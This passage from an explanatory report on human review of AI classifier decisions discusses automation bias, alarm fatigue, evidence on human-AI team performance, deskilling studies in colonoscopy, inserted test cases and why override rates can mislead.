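Experience helped in both studies, but only the brain scan study found very experienced readers who resisted the wrong answers completely. That result is based on 30 ratings per group, so it is weak evidence that experts are immune. The mammogram experiment is also limited, because its AI was simulated and was wrong on 30 percent of the later cases, three times as often as a 90 percent accurate classifier. Reviewers who see fewer mistakes might trust the machine even more.

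Automation bias undermines the independence that makes human review useful. In the running example, reviewers dismiss nine-tenths of the false alarms, which leaves 9,900 each day. If they dismissed only half, 49,500 would remain, and precision after review would fall from 45 percent to about 14 percent.

Language models may make the problem worse because their fluent explanations can sound more certain than the evidence allows. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. The lawyer who changed his labels in the opioid document comparison is only one case.

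Alarm fatigue leads to the opposite error, in which people dismiss a real alarm without looking properly. A school safety officer who cancels 99 of every 100 alerts has good reason to expect the next one to be false. Automation bias is therefore a bigger danger when the classifier is usually right, and alarm fatigue when it is usually wrong. Some reviewers may face both if they trust the machine when it clears a case and ignore it when it raises an alarm.

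### How well people and AI do together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

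On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments in the analysis makes the difference clear because each task had the same design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73 percent accurate, people were 55 percent accurate, and people with AI were 69 percent accurate. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again 73 percent accurate, but people were 81 percent accurate and people with AI were 90 percent accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

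The AI systems in those experiments are now old, and most were not language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers up to October 2026. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results measured the AI alone, so the second figure is much less certain than the total number of results suggests.

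AI agents found the papers and extracted the data for this update, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. The update covers writing and other creative work as well as decisions. It includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so many of the models in it are probably older than those companies use today. It is still the broadest evidence that combining people with models remains difficult even as the models improve.

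These averages apply mainly to systems in which a person sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision on every case. More than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis worked this way. If a language model makes fewer mistakes than a company's reviewers, letting them overrule it on any case could lower accuracy. Escalation avoids some of this loss because reviewers don't handle cases on which the classifier is confident.

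Few experiments have tested escalation or anything like it. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In the 2026 update, dividing the work was associated with better results, but those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways. An organisation therefore has to measure its own reviewers' accuracy on the cases they will receive, as Chow's rule requires.

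### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation can make the remaining human work harder. She wrote mainly about industrial plants where computers ran the process and operators took over when something went wrong. Designers automated the tasks they could specify and left the rest to the operator. Those leftover tasks were often the hardest, and they came up when the plant was already behaving strangely.

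An operator in that position needs more skill than average but gets less practice. Physical skills fade without use, and people recall knowledge less easily when they seldom use it. The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, so they could rely on skills their successors would never acquire. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which operators rarely have to step in, may require the most spending on training.

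She also thought people could not monitor machines well. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep looking for a rare event for more than about half an hour, according to the research she cites. She described such work as "very boring but very responsible". Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, and someone who has to step in suddenly lacks that background. A moderator who receives a post without the conversation around it has a similar problem.

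Her argument about lost practice applies less to people who decide difficult cases all day. The Postal Service's keyers got faster, if anything, after machines took over the easy addresses. The risk is greater for staff who only approve a machine's answers, or who take over only when it breaks down. Reviewers on a filtered queue can still forget what ordinary cases look like, and new recruits may never learn.

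### Does using AI weaken doctors' skills?

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, then switched it on or off depending on the date.

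The researchers looked only at examinations without AI. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

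The main objection is that other things changed at the same time. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that doctors might have found fewer growths simply because they were tired or hurried. He also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

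Other details of the study are reasons for some caution. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, and some decline towards the average was likely there anyway. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change. When the doctors used AI in the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, below the 28.4 percent they had found without it earlier. The difference could be due to chance, but one would also expect it if the later patients had fewer growths or the doctors had less time. In a published reply to letters, Budzyń and two colleagues described the study as a way to generate hypotheses.

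A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
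|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first and last periods, after adjustment for differences between patients. The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. The experienced doctors did no better while they had the AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may not have wanted to use it, and mention that the software's sound could be disturbing and its false markings tiring.

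Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so they may have searched less carefully out of habit. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any such habit had time to fade. An organisation whose classifier fails for a day would be in the same position as the Polish doctors, because its staff would have relied on the classifier until the day before. Neither study examined people who receive only the cases a machine can't decide.

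### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

A system can keep reviewers from copying the classifier by recording their decisions before showing them the classifier's. The MASAI trial used a version of this procedure for the software's marks, but every radiologist in the AI group had the same instructions, so we can't tell from the trial how much the procedure contributed to the good results.

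The method takes time. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study in which people did worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. For routine cases, an organisation might do better to show the machine's answer only when it differs from the reviewer's.

Hiding the classifier's answer is also harder than it sounds, because reviewers who see only flagged cases know that the classifier suspects each one. Mixing in cases that the classifier cleared, without marking them, would make the reviewers' judgments more independent.

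### Inserted test cases

Many countries require airports to test baggage screeners while they work. The X-ray machine adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, and screeners who spot it learn that it was a test. Becker and colleagues explain that under this system, called Threat Image Projection, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take extra training.

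Test cases may also make people better at finding real targets. In seven experiments by Wolfe's group, the only method that helped was interrupting the work with short bursts of cases in which targets were common and people were told whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues tried the method with 102 students, who looked for a T among Ls. Each student did two blocks of 250 ordinary searches, a tenth of which contained a T. Adding 50 test searches with feedback to one block, either in one burst or spread out, helped students find more of the Ts in that block's ordinary searches, and false alarms stayed rare.

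The benefit depended on the test cases resembling the real targets. When students had to look for both Ts and Os, they improved more on whichever letter appeared more often in the tests. An organisation that uses last year's scams as test cases may therefore train its reviewers to overlook newer ones. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

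Measuring accuracy takes far fewer test cases than improving it. In the student experiment, the tests added a fifth to the number of searches in a block. At that proportion, a team of 360 would need 72 more reviewers on each shift. To measure accuracy, a reviewer who decides 300 cases a shift could get six test violations each shift and complete 100 in 17 shifts. If the reviewer caught 90 of them, their true sensitivity on such cases would probably be between 82 and 95 percent. Tests with innocent cases would measure false alarms in the same way.

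Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. Reviewers already expect a classifier to make mistakes, so a few test cases should reduce their trust less, especially if managers explain the tests and tell reviewers afterwards which cases were tests.

### Ordinary cases and a slower pace

Bainbridge proposed that operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, similarly recommend that hospitals have regular periods of work without AI and keep separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. Separate records are useful because an average over both could hide a decline.

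There is little evidence that sometimes working without AI prevents a loss of skill. In the Polish centres, doctors did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after the software arrived, and their detection rate without it still fell. If the software caused the fall, switching it off on some days did not prevent the drop.

Rotating reviewers through ordinary cases also makes real positives rarer in their work, which could lead them to miss more of them. The practice therefore suits new staff better than a team that already struggles to stay alert. If the ordinary cases are a random sample of those the classifier cleared, reviewing them both trains staff and measures how much the classifier misses.

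In laboratory experiments, making people wait before they could answer did not remove the rare-target effect, which is discouraging for the idea of limiting the pace of review. Using an eye tracker to show people which parts of the picture they had not looked at did not remove the effect either. If people's minds are wandering, more time with each picture may just mean more time spent distracted.

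These experiments gave people at least as much time as they wanted, so they don't show that an organisation can safely demand faster work. The crowded schedule in Poland is a plausible reason for missed adenomas. Shorter spells on a monotonous queue would address inattention more directly than a minimum time per case. A button to undo the last decision could also help, because people sometimes get so used to quickly answering "nothing there" that they notice a mistake just after making it.

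### What an override rate can show

An override rate is the share of the classifier's decisions that reviewers reverse. Organisations like it because it takes no extra work to collect, but a low rate can mean either that the classifier is nearly always right or that reviewers approve its decisions whether or not they are right. The table compares two teams that review 1,000 flagged cases each and assumes, for simplicity, that neither team rejects a correct flag.

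| | Good classifier, attentive reviewers | Poor classifier, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| False flags among the 1,000 | 50 | 300 |
| False flags that reviewers reject | 45 | 45 |
| Override rate | 4.5 percent | 4.5 percent |
| False flags that stand | 5 | 255 |
| Rejected out of 100 inserted false flags | 90 | 15 |

Only the last row, from the test cases, distinguishes the two teams in practice, because the organisation doesn't know how many of the real flags are false. It can also use the test results to estimate that number. Let a be the share of false test flags that reviewers reject, and b the share of correct test flags that they wrongly reject. Then

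share of flags that are false = (override rate − b) ÷ (a − b).

With b at zero, this gives 5 percent for the first team (0.045 ÷ 0.90) and 30 percent for the second (0.045 ÷ 0.15). The estimate is reliable only if the test cases are about as hard as the real ones. If the test cases are easier, a will be too high and the classifier will look better than it is.

People often watch for drift by tracking the override rate, but drift can change that rate surprisingly little. The next table uses the running example, with reviewers who correctly judge about 90 percent of real violations and about 90 percent of false alarms.

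| Per day | Normal | False alarm rate rises from 10 to 12 percent | Sensitivity falls from 90 to 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged cases | 108,000 | 127,800 | 107,000 |
| Violations the classifier misses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Override rate | 83.3 percent | 84.4 percent | 84.0 percent |

With this many cases, chance would move the daily rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so an analyst could notice either change. But the override rate would rise just as much if reviewers began rejecting 91 percent of false alarms instead of 90. Regular test cases would show whether the reviewers had changed.

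The number of flags is a better warning of extra false alarms, since it rises by 18 percent. When sensitivity falls, the classifier misses twice as many violations but flags only 1 percent fewer cases, so the number of flags gives almost no warning. The organisation has to audit cleared cases often enough to notice that kind of drift.
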